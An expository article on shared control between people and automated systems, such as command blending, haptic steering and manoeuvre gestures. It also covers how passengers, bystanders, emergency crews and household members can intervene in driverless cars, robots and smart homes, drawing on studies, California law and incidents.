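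UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. One of them, the draft UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. According to a notice by the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. The United States takes part through a parallel agreement that lets each country decide how much of a global regulation to adopt, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains.

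Many driverless cars would need rules on remote assistance, but the responsible UN working group lists it among the subjects that the first version of the new rules does not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. For now, countries have to settle it themselves. Germany, for example, has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, for a five-year trial period.

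## Sharing control between person and machine

Under shared control, person and machine steer at the same time, so a driver can adjust the car's position without taking over. Suppose she wants more room beside a lorry in a bend. She pushes on the wheel until the car runs 30 centimetres further left, while the steering assistance keeps following the bend. When she stops pushing, the car moves back to the middle of the lane. Under traded control, where person and machine take turns steering, she would have to switch off the assistance, steer through the bend herself and then switch the assistance on again.

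Engineers have built shared control in several ways. Software can combine the person's command and the machine's into one, both can apply force to the same steering wheel, or the person can choose a manoeuvre and let the machine carry it out.

### Blending two commands

Let h be the person's command, m the machine's command and a the machine's weight, a number between 0 and 1. Blending then gives

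executed command = (1 − a) × h + a × m

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many earlier methods for helping people control robots remotely fit this formula. A complete takeover also fits it, with a weight that switches between 0 and 1.

Suppose a driver steers 10 degrees to the left (−10), the machine steers 2 degrees to the right (+2) and the machine's weight is 0.3. The car then receives 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 2 = −6.4 degrees, so it turns left less sharply than the driver steered.

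The weight matters most when the two disagree completely. The table shows what happens if the machine steers 10 degrees to the right.

| Machine's weight | Result if she steers 10° left | How far left she must steer to cancel the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6° left | 2.5° |
| 0.3 | 4° left | 4.3° |
| 0.5 | straight ahead | 10° |
| 0.7 | 4° right | 23.3° |
| 0.9 | 8° right | 90° |

At a weight of 0.5, opposing commands of equal size cancel out, so from that point on she can no longer reverse the machine's command with an equal and opposite one. She can still steer further, unless the joystick is already at its stop.

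Dragan and Srinivasa proved that a person can almost always get out of such a standstill. The exceptions are a machine that opposes every command with exactly the weight needed to cancel it, and a machine that has full control and stays still. In practice, a person can get a stuck robot arm moving by pushing it sideways, but getting it where she wants it is harder.

Averaging can also turn two good plans into a bad one. If a driver steers left around a tree and the machine steers right, averaging the two sends the car into the tree. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, warn of similar collisions when a person and a robot arm choose different ways around an obstacle.

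### Inferring what the person wants

The machine's command helps only if it serves the person's goal. If someone is steering a robot arm toward one of several objects on a table, the software has to infer which one.

A simple rule for guessing which object a person wants a robot's hand to reach is to pick the nearest one. Dragan and Srinivasa compared it with a rule that also considers where the movement began. Suppose the direct path from the start is 40 centimetres to a cup and 60 to a bottle. The hand has travelled 30 centimetres and is now 25 from the cup and 31 from the bottle. The whole path would be 55 centimetres to the cup, a detour of 15, and 61 to the bottle, a detour of only 1. The bottle is therefore the more likely goal, although the cup is nearer. On recorded movements, the rule that considers the starting point identified the right object for much more of the way than the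 nearest-object rule did.

Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, also used the operator's gaze. An eye tracker recorded where she looked on the screen, and the software combined this with her joystick movements to update a probability b for each of six possible objects. It then calculated the machine's weight from the entropy of these probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

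H = −Σ b × ln b

a = 1 − H / ln 6

At the start, all six objects are equally likely, so H equals ln 6 and the person has full control. If the probability of one object rises to 90 per cent and the other five fall to 2 per cent each, the machine's weight is 0.73.

Twenty people used the system to pick items out of a box, and also tried two distance-based methods. One pulled the arm towards nearby objects. The other left the person in control until the hand came close to a known target, then finished the approach automatically.

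| Method | Time per item | Path of the hand | Joystick input (relative units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze and joystick | 4.4 s | 0.47 m | 20 |
| Known target, help only near it | 11.2 s | 0.84 m | 50 |
| Pull towards nearby objects | 24.7 s | 2.37 m | 108 |

The method with the known target was slower even though it did not have to infer the target, so much of the benefit seems to have come from helping early. People felt about equally in control with both methods (5.65 and 5.80 out of 7). Genua and colleagues did not test the system without gaze, so it is unclear how much the eye tracker contributed. They also did not compare it with plain manual control.

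The entropy formula has a weakness when two objects are equally likely and the other four are ruled out. H is then ln 2, which still gives the machine most of the control, with a weight of 0.61. Since the software weights its targets by their probabilities, it would pull the hand towards a point between the two objects. This would continue until the operator showed which object they wanted, probably with their next glance.

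### When the inference is wrong

In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, eight students moved their own arms to control a robot arm and had to grasp one of two objects. In half the tasks, the researchers set the software to target the wrong object at first. They compared a timid version of the software, which never took full control, with an aggressive version, which took full control once its confidence passed a threshold.

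Tasks took 28 seconds on average, and a wrong inference added 30 seconds. The timid version was better when the software was wrong, but the aggressive version was faster for every student when the software was right and the object was hard to reach. Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that the aggressive version saves time overall only if the inference is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases. This figure is rough because the study had eight students.

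Most students noticed the error and moved against the robot, which lowered the software's confidence and gave them back control. People can correct a wrong inference sooner if they know what the software has inferred. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people sorted and shelved objects with a robot arm whose software blended its commands with theirs. In some trials, a box on the screen marked the object the software had inferred as the person's goal, or a voice named it. In those trials, the inferred goal matched the person's real goal more of the time and changed less often.

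Showing the probabilities of all the objects brought no further improvement. Just over half the participants liked this display for the simple shelving task. For sorting a cluttered table, nearly half preferred the single box, and only 16 per cent chose the display with all the probabilities. Constant spoken percentages were unpopular in both tasks.

### Weighting by agreement

Zhou and colleagues avoided inferring the person's goal. Their robot arm ran on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One version of the system set the weight by comparing the directions of the two commands. With c for the cosine of the angle between them, the model's weight was

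a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6c))

If both commands point the same way, c is 1 and the model has almost full control. If the person pulls straight back, c is −1 and the model's weight falls to 0.002. If the commands are at right angles, the person and the model have equal weight. The person can therefore always retreat, but she has less control when she wants to go around something.

Zhou and colleagues compared this version with one that used a fixed weight of 0.5 and one that gave the person complete control whenever she moved the joystick. In all three, the model had full control when the person wasn't moving the joystick. Thirteen people used a real robot arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup.

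| Control of the real arm | Success | Time with human input | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 0% | – |
| Person alone | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 |
| Fixed weight of 0.5 | 64.3% | 45.4% | 38.5 |
| Weight set by agreement | 67.2% | 43.0% | 41.2 |
| Full control on touching the joystick | 77.4% | 44.3% | 36.2 |

The most successful version on the real arm used traded control with very quick switches instead of averaging the commands. Every touch of the joystick took control and every release gave it back. In simulation, the agreement formula did best, with 75 per cent success. The fixed weight was 0.5, the value at which equal and opposite commands cancel. It had a success rate of 44 per cent, no better than the person alone, probably because one task required long movements directly against the model.

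The model nearly always failed at these tasks by itself. Sharing control helps less when the machine already performs well. In another simulated test, the model alone completed 91 per cent of the steps. Occasional corrections by an expert raised this to 95 per cent, with human input in only 14 per cent of the time steps.

### Pushing on the same wheel

In haptic shared control, a motor turns the steering wheel towards the angle the machine has calculated while the driver holds the same wheel. Their forces combine, so if the motor applies 2 newton metres to the right and the driver applies 3 to the left, the wheel receives 1 newton metre to the left. The driver can feel which way the machine is steering, whereas blending software can weaken a person's command without them noticing. She can also overpower the motor if the designers have limited its force enough.

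The stiffness of the guidance determines how hard a driver has to push against it. If the motor applies 0.1 newton metres for every degree between the actual and the calculated angle, a driver who holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the calculated angle works against 1 newton metre. At 0.4 newton metres per degree, she works against 4. Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) write in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* that stiffer guidance improves driving, but drivers have to fight larger forces and accept it less readily.

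Haptic guidance can help in an emergency. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) describes an experiment by Mulder and Abbink in which drivers were 1.4 seconds from hitting an obstacle. They hit it in 15.2 per cent of cases with the guidance and in 21.2 per cent without it.

De Winter and Dodou argue in *Preparing drivers for dangerous situations* that improving routine driving isn't the most important thing for safety. They ask what happens when driver and machine disagree in a dangerous situation, or when the guidance is wrong or suddenly stops.

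A simulator experiment tested the last case with 32 drivers, who followed a winding lane, 3.6 metres wide, at 100 km/h. Near the end of each drive, the guidance switched off without warning just before a bend. The table compares how far drivers strayed from the middle of the lane in that bend and in a similar earlier one.

| Guidance | Average distance from the middle, whole drive | Largest distance in the earlier bend | Largest distance after the switch-off |
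|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 m | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Only when more than 0.5 m off | 0.21 m | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
| Continuous | 0.16 m | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Continuous, twice as strong | 0.14 m | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

With stronger continuous guidance, people drove better while it was on and worse just after it stopped. Some had let the motor do most of the steering. With the strong guidance, a driver who let go of the wheel would still have kept closer to the middle than the average person steering alone. Others had been pushing against the motor, so when it stopped, their push tended to carry them towards the inside of the bend.

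The after-effect was brief, and even a deviation of 0.68 metres would, on average, leave a car of ordinary width inside its lane. But the drivers knew the guidance might fail and had used it for only a few minutes at a time. Guidance that acted only on deviations of more than half a metre caused no measurable after-effect and prevented large errors as well as continuous guidance did. It is probably the better choice where a sudden failure would be dangerous, although some drivers found its on-off behaviour annoying.

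### Sharing and trading in the same car

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic shared control with traded control. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic on a simulated country road. The car kept its speed at 50 km/h, so they could only steer. In every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In the traded version, a light push on the wheel switched the steering assistance off, and the assistance returned gradually once the driver had stopped pushing for a second.

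With shared control, drivers responded sooner, used less peak force and kept a longer minimum time to collision. The response times are not quite comparable, because George and colleagues counted the first opposing force on the wheel as a response when control was shared. A driver gripping the wheel firmly may oppose the motor before noticing the motorcyclist. The longer minimum time to collision is better evidence that sharing helped, because it doesn't depend on that definition.

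Drivers also had to correct the car more often when they shared control with it. Engineers could improve both versions, since the car followed a fixed path and gave no alerts.

### Choosing the manoeuvre

A person and a machine can also divide a task by level. Driving includes choosing a route, choosing manoeuvres such as a lane change, and stabilising the car by constantly adjusting steering and speed. If the driver chooses the manoeuvre and the car carries it out, she can overtake a lorry without touching the pedals.

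The idea for the German project Vorreiter came from horse riding. A rider influences a horse continuously through the reins but can also start a sequence of movements with a brief signal. *Biologically Inspired Automotive User Interfaces for Partially and Highly Automated Maneuver Gestures* (Herzberger, Usai and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in a car. The car displays the manoeuvres currently possible. The driver twists or pushes the steering wheel, or swipes along its rim, in the direction she wants to go. The car checks that the manoeuvre is safe, then carries it out. She can abort it with a gesture in the opposite direction.

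In a simulator test with 26 people, drivers and car dealt correctly with more than 75 per cent of the situations in each version. That is encouraging for a prototype, but a failure rate of up to a quarter would be far too high on a real road. The gestures caused the most trouble when drivers also had to keep a hand on the wheel to steer. The car sometimes registered a resting hand as part of a swipe. If a driver twisted the wheel too gently, the car did not register the gesture, and she slowly steered into the next lane while believing she had ordered a lane change. This form of mode confusion arises because drivers use the same wheel to steer and to give orders.

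People preferred twisting and pushing to swiping. When the car drove itself and they used the wheel only for gestures, they even preferred twisting and pushing to driving manually.

For *User-Defined Voice and Mid-Air Gesture Commands*, Detjen, Faltaous and colleagues (2019) asked 20 people in a parked car how they would order manoeuvres without touching anything. They watched a film of an automated drive and responded to symbols for turning, changing lanes, stopping or parking. Voice commands took 0.88 seconds on average and hand gestures 2.76 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car covers 24 metres during the voice command and 77 during the gesture. If a driver 100 metres from a motorway exit decides to take it, a gesture leaves the car less than a second to recognise the command and act.

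The time difference between voice commands and gestures is probably smaller in practice. Detjen and colleagues timed computer-generated English versions of what the German participants had said, which left out any hesitation. Some participants also held a stop gesture until the car in the film had stopped, which lengthened the gesture times. Still, 14 of the 20 participants preferred voice. Gestures remain useful when passengers are talking.

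Many participants said only "right", whether they wanted to turn or change lanes. Detjen and colleagues argue that the car can infer from its position which manoeuvre is possible. But near a junction on a road with several lanes, both may be possible, and the car would have to ask the driver.

### Conflict, responsibility and effort

People and machines that share control can work against each other. In the simulator of George and colleagues, the harder drivers and car pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt that the car understood them. The car followed a fixed path, so this feeling did not reflect any real understanding. Designers may therefore be able to make guidance feel cooperative just by tuning the forces. This makes it more pleasant but could also lead drivers to trust it more than they should. A safer remedy is to reduce the disagreements, for example by letting drivers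 choose their own line within the lane and guiding them only when they leave a safe margin.

Responsibility is harder to settle under shared control, because the executed command is neither the person's nor the machine's. In the example at the beginning, the driver's command was −10 degrees, the machine's was +2, and the car received −6.4. Drivers' comments to George and colleagues suggest that responsibility does not always feel clearer under traded control, even though only one of the two steers at any moment. One driver felt less responsible when shared steering forced certain moves, and another when traded control left nothing for the hands to do.

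Recording both commands and the weight would help investigators after an accident. Suppose the record shows that a driver steered 10 degrees left, the machine steered 10 degrees right and the machine's weight was 0.8. The car then steered 6 degrees right against her will, so it would be unfair to blame her for the direction. With haptic control, the record must include the force from each side, since the wheel angle alone does not show who was pushing.

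Banik and Hovakimyan object that blending requires the operator to give commands at every moment, which is tiring and makes it hard to supervise several machines. They prefer a machine that works alone until an override is worthwhile. Their objection applies to systems that stop helping when the person stops steering, but not to the robot arm of Zhou and colleagues, which carried on by itself when the person released the joystick. The person still had to watch the arm, and one driver in the study by George and colleagues said that the need for constant vigilance reduced the feeling of control. For a person in charge of 20 delivery robots, choosing manoeuvres is more realistic than sharing the steering.

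Some effort may be worthwhile for a driver, because people who only watch a machine lose track of what it is doing. Some people also want to do the work themselves. Zhou and colleagues tested their robot arm with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who operated large joysticks with his shoulders and had long experience of controlling robots. With the model's help, he finished tasks on the real arm 15.5 per cent faster and succeeded just as often. He still found direct control less tiring on the real arm and ranked it first.

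## Intervention by people who do not operate the system

A pedestrian who finds a driverless taxi blocking her street may notice the problem long before the operator, who could be in another state, but she has fewer ways to do anything about it. Unlike a driver who shares the steering with her car, she has no controls, and she may not know whom to call.

| Person | What they can see | What they can reach and command | Whose interests conflict with theirs |
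|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi passenger | The road, and the planned route on a screen | Destination, horn, a request to pull over, a call to support | Other drivers, whom a sudden stop could endanger |
| Bystander | The car, but not its plan | The space in front of the car, a phone | The passenger, who wants to keep going |
| Police officer or firefighter | The whole scene | Hand signals, the company's hotline, a door, sometimes the steering wheel | The company, which does not want strangers driving its cars |
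| Resident or guest | Effects such as cold or darkness | Wall switches, and the app if the account holder grants access | Others in the household |
| Co-worker near a robot | The robot's movements | The nearest emergency stop, but rarely the settings | Colleagues whose work stops too |

### Passengers in driverless taxis

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California regulator that licenses its passenger service, describes several controls for riders. Riders can change the drop-off point during the trip, sound the horn, and use the car's screen to report that they urgently need support. They can also request a stop, and the car pulls over once it finds a place its software classifies as safe.

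These controls do not let passengers brake the car directly, with good reason, since a passenger who could stop it instantly might do so in the middle lane of a motorway. But the request to pull over depends on the same software that may be causing the problem.

In May 2026, Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a Waymo ride along Highway 101 to San Francisco when the car reached a construction zone. He told reporters that it drove through the cones and sped up, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Police followed the car with Slade still inside. He could not safely jump out at that speed, and a safe stop depended on the same software that had just driven into a closed part of the road.

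A car can trap a passenger even at low speed. In a case made public in January 2025, Mike Johns was on his way to an airport in Arizona when his Waymo began circling a car park. It made about eight circuits while he was on the phone to a support agent. Waymo said a software update had since fixed the fault.

### Bystanders

A bystander usually has to go through several other people to get a driverless car moved. She calls the police, a dispatcher calls the company, and a remote operator instructs the car. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited behind two Waymos at a junction for 50 minutes before she called the police.

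Bystanders can stop a driverless taxi much more easily than they can move one, because it stops for obstacles, including anyone standing in its way. In 2023, activists immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets (California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). In San Francisco in 2024, two men kept a Waymo from moving by standing in front of it while they demanded the phone number of the woman inside.

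The passenger could not order the car to drive at the men, and no sensible designer would let her. She needs locked doors, a quick connection to someone who can call the police, and perhaps a car that can back away when the road behind it is clear.

### The San Francisco blackout

Emergency crews have more authority than other bystanders, but until recently they had few practical ways to use it. During the power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and demanded that the company take its cars off the streets.

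Dispatchers made one call for every 51 stops. Many of the other stopped cars presumably moved on by themselves or with help from remote staff, but Waymo still received more calls than it could answer promptly. It later updated its software to better handle junctions where the traffic lights are out.

### California's rules since July 2026

A California law that took effect on 1 July 2026 requires driverless-car companies to give emergency officials direct contact with a remote operator. According to the text reproduced by FindLaw, a legal information website, a remote operator must answer the company's emergency line within 30 seconds, and each car must have a voice link that reaches an operator just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

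Officials can also tell a company to keep its whole fleet out of an area. According to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an announcement by California's Department of Motor Vehicles, cars already inside the area must leave and others may not enter. The company has two minutes to send the instruction to its cars. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers a kilometre in that time, so some cars may still enter the area. The law sets no deadline for clearing the area, and a car stuck in traffic could not meet one.

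If a car has an onboard override system, the law requires the company to give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. The law does not require every car to have such a system, and it gives no powers to passengers or bystanders, who still have to rely on the company or the police.

The Department of Motor Vehicles used to be able only to suspend or revoke a company's permit, and it seldom did. It can now also reduce a fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person on board. Since 1 July 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule. But the California State Assembly points out that the notice carries no specified penalty, and that it is unclear what the department will do with it.

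### Moving a driverless car out of the way

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) explains how emergency crews can deal with its Jaguar cars. The car will not drive itself while a door is open, so opening one is the simplest way to keep it still. If the doors are locked, crews can ask Waymo to unlock them remotely, or break a window if they need to get in immediately. People cannot operate the gear selector, parking brake or power button while the car is in autonomous mode.

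Moving the car takes longer. An officer has to call the hotline or press a button on the steering wheel, identify himself and ask the staff to authorise manual mode. The staff may ask him for proof of identity. Once they authorise it, he can check that he has control by changing gear.

A deputy constable in Dallas had to take manual control of an empty Waymo that was blocking the road near a fatal apartment explosion. According to Guessing Headlights' *A Dallas Deputy Constable Had to Physically Drive a Leaderless Waymo*, he shouted at the car, grabbed the steering wheel and then pressed the button for rider support. An employee answered after more than a minute and described the problem as "a minor issue". The deputy got manual control another two minutes and eight seconds later, after about three and a half minutes in total.

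California's 30-second limit, which does not apply in Texas, would have shortened the first wait. But most of the delay came after the employee answered, and the California law sets no limit for that period. A better rule would measure the time from the officer's first request until the car moves.

The Zoox robotaxi cannot be driven by hand because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Zoox (2025) therefore provides instructions for deactivating the vehicle's autonomous mode, removing the vehicle from the road and reaching the people inside.

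A quick answer on the phone does not help if the car has no power. On 4 July 2026, three days after California's law took effect, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of charge and needed a tow. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that they blocked traffic for hours. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, adds that one car drove over a lit firework and caught fire. Nobody was hurt.

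Waymo's guide recommends removing its cars with a flatbed truck, because towing them on their wheels can cause serious damage. If a car is stuck in a jam, the truck has to get through the same traffic to reach it. A company can avoid most of these problems by sending cars to charge before a large event or by keeping them away from it.

In other situations, even 30 seconds is too long. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo tries to get around police cars that are holding back traffic. The officers had given their command with their cars, in a way that human drivers understand. If a driverless car misses such a command, officers cannot correct it quickly enough through a hotline.

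Training helps only if it reaches the people on the scene. Waymo has trained more than 35,000 emergency workers at over 150 agencies in person, but a city's crews may encounter cars from several companies, each with its own procedure. The California DMV requires every company to publish a plan that tells crews how to recognise autonomous mode, switch it off and get the car off the road, and to review the plan every year. It does not require the controls to be the same across companies. A standard handle in the same place on every car would probably be more useful in smoke and darkness than several good manuals.

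The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) analyses a bill that proposed further requirements, including local technicians and manual override systems. The California State Assembly describes proposals that would let emergency crews and tow operators disable a car, or put it in neutral and push it aside. Companies would also have to send technicians immediately and notify cities of fleet-wide failures.

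Driverless taxis may still be safer than human drivers. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that cites Waymo's data showing fewer serious-injury crashes, as well as disruptions to emergency responses. Crash statistics are not enough to determine whether the taxis are safer overall, because they exclude harm to patients whose ambulances arrive late.

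### Who may override whom at home

In a shared home, people who disagree about a setting may all have a good claim to control it. Suppose a resident sets the living room to 21 °C on the wall thermostat, and her partner, who is at work, lowers it to 17 °C from his phone to save money. If the account is his and the system gives the account holder priority, she may not be able to change it back.

A reasonable order of priority would put protection against frost and fire first, then the people in the room, then the household's schedule and finally anyone who is away. The person in the room feels the cold and can see whether somebody is asleep or ill. But someone who is away can have good reasons to intervene, for example if a parent with dementia has set the heating to 30 °C. The system could let the absent person prevent dangerous temperatures without giving them control over comfortable ones.

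Herrmann and colleagues argue that all participants should be able to intervene, not only people in certain roles. At home, that includes guests and children who do not have the app. Herrmann adds that designers should consider the physical places where a person can start an intervention. A visitor can find a wall switch in the dark and use it without an account.

Other people also need to know that an override is active. An ordinary wall switch cuts the power to a smart bulb, so neither the app nor the evening schedule can control it until somebody turns the switch back on. The next person to open the app may see only that the bulb is offline and think it is broken. A smart switch that leaves the bulb powered could instead report "off at the wall". For the heating, the thermostat could show "17 °C, set remotely, until 18:00" and offer a button to change it.

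### Cancelling an alarm

A security service has to decide whether the person cancelling an alarm is entitled to. In a typical system, a sensor detects an open door and the resident has perhaps 30 seconds to enter a code. If she doesn't, the siren sounds and the system alerts a monitoring centre. An employee calls her and asks for a password before cancelling the alarm.

The check takes time, but so do false alarms, which in American studies made up 94 to 98 per cent of the burglar alarms that police answered. An intruder with three attempts at a random four-digit code has a 0.03 per cent chance of guessing it, but he is much more likely to succeed if he can force the resident to enter it.

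Some systems therefore have a duress code. Like the normal code, it stops the siren and makes the panel show that all is well, but it also sends the monitoring centre a silent call for help. The employee there must not ring back to ask whether the resident meant it, because the intruder may be listening. The resident must also remember under stress which code is which.

When a medical alarm goes off, the service should talk to the person long enough to judge her condition, because confirming her identity doesn't show whether she needs help. A woman who has fallen and hit her head, for example, may be confused and say she is fine. If she cannot remember her password, sending help she may not need is safer than sending none.

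### Control used against a partner

Some people use a home's controls to frighten or punish the person they live with. For a 2018 New York Times report, Nellie Bowles interviewed more than 30 people, including victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers and shelter workers. Women described air conditioners that switched off by themselves, door codes that changed every day and doorbells that rang when nobody was there. Their partners or former partners were controlling the devices through apps.

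In the same year, a British court jailed a man for eleven months after he listened to his estranged wife through a tablet on the kitchen wall. The tablet controlled the heating, lights and alarm.

These cases show that the abuse happens, but not how often. The British charity Refuge reported in 2020 that 72 per cent of the women who used its services had experienced abuse through technology. That figure also includes abuse through phones and social media, and women who seek help from a charity are not a random sample.

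Often one partner installs the devices and holds the only account with full powers. Better passwords do not help the other partner, because the account holder does not have to break into anything. The company may see the account holder as the legitimate owner even after he has moved out. Reuters reported in 2023 that a woman in San Francisco had asked Tesla to end her husband's remote access to their car, and that Tesla had refused because he was a co-owner.

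Under a California law passed in 2024, a survivor of domestic violence can ask a carmaker to cut off another person's remote access, and the company must do so within two business days. That is a long wait for someone who has to leave the same night. A switch inside the car would cut off access immediately, but the abuser might notice and react violently. Advocates therefore advise victims to make a safety plan before they disconnect anything.

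### The access problem

A control that anyone can use quickly is easy to misuse, but requiring a login may make it useless in an emergency. The right balance depends on what the control does. Suppose that each year, 100 people use a control for a good reason and 20 misuse it. An identity check would prevent all the misuse but delay the 100 people with a good reason. The following costs are invented.

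| Control | Average harm per misuse | Average harm per delayed use | Yearly harm without a check | Yearly harm with a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine | €200 | €5,000 | €4,000 | €500,000 |
| Drive the machine | €50,000 | €1,000 | €1,000,000 | €100,000 |

On these figures, anyone should be able to stop the machine, but only authorised people should be able to drive it. Waymo's cars work roughly this way, since an open door keeps them still but manual driving needs permission. This arrangement works badly at a fire, where a stationary car is the hazard. If each delay cost €20,000, requiring permission to drive would cause €2 million of harm a year, twice as much as the misuse it prevented.

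One remedy is to limit each person's powers to what their role requires. A firefighter needs to move a car only 20 metres. If she could only put it in neutral or drive it at walking pace without permission, a thief would gain little from the same control. Limited powers are also useful at home, where a guest can control the lights and heating in one room without access to the locks or cameras.

Factories usually let any co-worker stop a machine but restrict who may restart it, which suits machines that are safe when stopped. Switching off a safety function such as automatic braking is dangerous, so Herrmann and colleagues suggest requiring two people to agree to suspend it but letting either one end the suspension alone.

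Any passenger on a train can pull the emergency handle, but on many trains the trained driver can delay the stop until the train has left a tunnel, where a fire would be harder to escape. A remote operator could similarly delay the stop when a passenger asks a driverless taxi to stop on a bridge, if the operator answers in time.

Giving local controls priority over remote ones protects people from an abusive partner who is elsewhere, works during a network failure, and means that an attacker has to be there in person. But it does not protect a victim who still lives with her abuser, and a burglar can also use local controls. Controls that open doors or switch off alarms therefore need a code even when used on site.

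Logs let people find out afterwards who did what. A record showing that the same phone turned off the heating every night could help a victim in court, and the prospect of a record may deter an officer from taking over a taxi without good reason. But a household log also shows when someone comes home, goes to bed or turns on a light in the spare room. If an abuser holds the account and only he can read the log, he gains information that his victim cannot see. All residents should be able to see commands that affect them, and the system should delete routine entries after a short time.

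### Remote commands from manufacturers and attackers

A remote control that reaches one machine often reaches thousands. Manufacturers have legitimate uses for it, such as disabling stolen machines. In 2022, thieves took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, a Ukrainian city occupied by Russian troops, and moved it to Chechnya, but they could not use it because somebody had locked it remotely. A farmer who has bought a tractor, however, may not want someone else to be able to switch it off.

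Attackers can use the same kind of access. In April 2025, attackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, through a control panel that was reachable over the internet. About 500 litres a second flowed out for four hours before staff noticed. The water did no damage, and Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. The dam's own staff needed the remote control, because without it someone would have had to go to the valve each time. It would have helped to have a stronger login, an alarm for every large remote change, and a limit on how far the valve could open without confirmation on site.

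California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies to certify that their driverless cars meet industry standards for defending against false control commands. The requirement matters more now that companies must also let outsiders request a stop or clear an area. An impostor who convinced a company that he was a police dispatcher could send its fleet away from a whole district. The company should therefore verify in advance who can send such messages, rather than during an emergency.

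In 2025, Ruter, the public transport authority in Oslo, checked its electric buses for remote access and found that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could update each bus's software over the mobile network, including the system that controls the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could have used this access to stop the buses, though Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever done so. Removing the SIM card would cut the connection but also stop remote updates, including any that fix security faults.

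## Ending an intervention and learning from it

After a firefighter has driven a robotaxi out of the way, somebody has to decide when it may drive itself again, and its software has to work out where it is. People lose the automation's help or protection while it stays off, but if it resumes too early, it may act while someone is still in the way. When people have to make the same correction every day, it is usually better to change the system.

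### Returning control to the machine

Control can return to the machine after a set time, after a particular event or on an explicit command. A timer suits a truck's braking assistant but not a metal press, which should stay still until someone has checked the danger zone. An event, such as the last child walking past a parking car, works only if a sensor reliably detects it.

Before a machine resumes after an intervention, it has to update its information about its surroundings. Suppose a worker pauses a robot arm that is stacking boxes, pushes the pallet aside to pick up a tool and then lets the arm continue. If the arm still uses the pallet position it measured before the pause, it may drop the next box on the floor.

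1. The arm discards the positions it stored before the pause and measures again.

2. It compares the new measurements with the old ones. If the pallet has moved 30 centimetres, it plans a new path. If the pallet is gone, it stays where it is and asks for help.

3. It signals that it is about to move.

4. It makes the first movement slowly, so that the worker can still stop it.

People also need to know whether the automation has resumed. In July 2013, the pilot of an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco pulled the thrust levers back to idle by hand. This put the autothrottle, which normally maintains the selected speed, into a mode in which it did not move the levers. The pilot still expected it to maintain the speed. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed and hit the sea wall in front of the runway, and three people died. Herrmann and colleagues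 cite the accident to show why an intervention's status and effects must always be clear.

### Emergency braking in trucks

A truck's emergency braking assistant warns the driver of a collision and brakes if she does not react. Seiniger (2021) explains in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles* that the assistant cannot reliably detect what the driver intends and usually has incomplete information about the scene. It can therefore brake safely only once she can no longer steer around the obstacle, about two seconds before impact for a truck and one second for a car. She can always override it because its calculation may be wrong.

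The driver can therefore cancel a single unwanted braking without switching the assistant off. Some drivers switch it off anyway, and the consequences can be severe. IGARR's *Draft change to the UN Regulation No. 131* (2022) cites studies from six European countries in which rear-end collisions involving heavy vehicles killed more than 1,000 people between 2016 and 2018. In over half of the cases, the heavy vehicle hit another vehicle that was stationary or had just stopped.

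According to Herrmann, drivers switch the assistant off after unwanted braking and forget to switch it back on. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2022) says instead that drivers apparently want to follow the vehicle in front more closely. A German government study, described on the transport ministry's page *emergency braking systems* (BMDV), gives some support to the second explanation. In test drives on motorways, the researchers found no false warnings or false braking except in a few cases at construction sites. Both motives probably exist, but a timer only helps drivers who forget to switch the assistant back on.

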